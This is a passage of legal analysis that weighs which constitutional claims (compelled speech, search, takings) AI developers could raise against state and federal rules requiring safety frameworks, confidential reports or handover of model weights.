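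Redaction often suits both sides better. A judge could let a developer withhold a particular secret and leave the rest of the duty in force. Legislators can also write redaction into the law, as California, New York and Illinois did for published safety documents. xAI criticized AB 2013 for having no way to mark information as confidential, but that criticism wouldn't apply to those states' frontier laws.

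### Which claim suits which demand

Compelled speech is the strongest claim against a requirement to publish a safety framework. The developer has to tell the public how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, much as the online services had to report on risks to children. Some of this disclosure is hard to describe as commercial speech. Bernal's reasoning depended on customers choosing between models, but a framework must also cover models that only the developer's staff use.

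The state has good replies. A framework mainly describes the developer's own policies, and the Ninth Circuit suggested in the social media case that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. Preventing mass casualties is also about as compelling as a state interest can be. The law could survive even strict scrutiny, though the state would have to explain why confidential reports wouldn't be enough. Requiring developers to report basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, is much easier to defend than requiring them to publish the framework.

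No constitutional claim is very strong against a confidential report. A developer could call the report compelled speech, but the public never sees it, and the same theory would threaten the requirement to file tax returns. A search claim fits better because officials are collecting private information, although *Morton Salt* makes such a claim hard to win unless officials ask for too much. For federal reports, a developer would do better to argue that the Defense Production Act doesn't authorize them.

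If officials later published a report that the law required them to keep secret, the takings claim would become the developer's strongest. The developer could compare itself to Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. That comparison would be stronger in California or Illinois than in New York, where officials have more freedom to share reports and developers therefore have a weaker guarantee of secrecy.

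A search claim is the best choice for challenging a handover of model weights. The developer doesn't have to say anything to the public, so the speech precedents help it less. It has an excellent argument that the weights are a trade secret, but if the federal government took them, the developer would normally have to seek compensation afterwards under *Monsanto*. That compensation might be small if officials kept the copy secure, because the developer could still sell the model. A search claim could stop the handover before it happened, or at least make officials justify it to a judge first.
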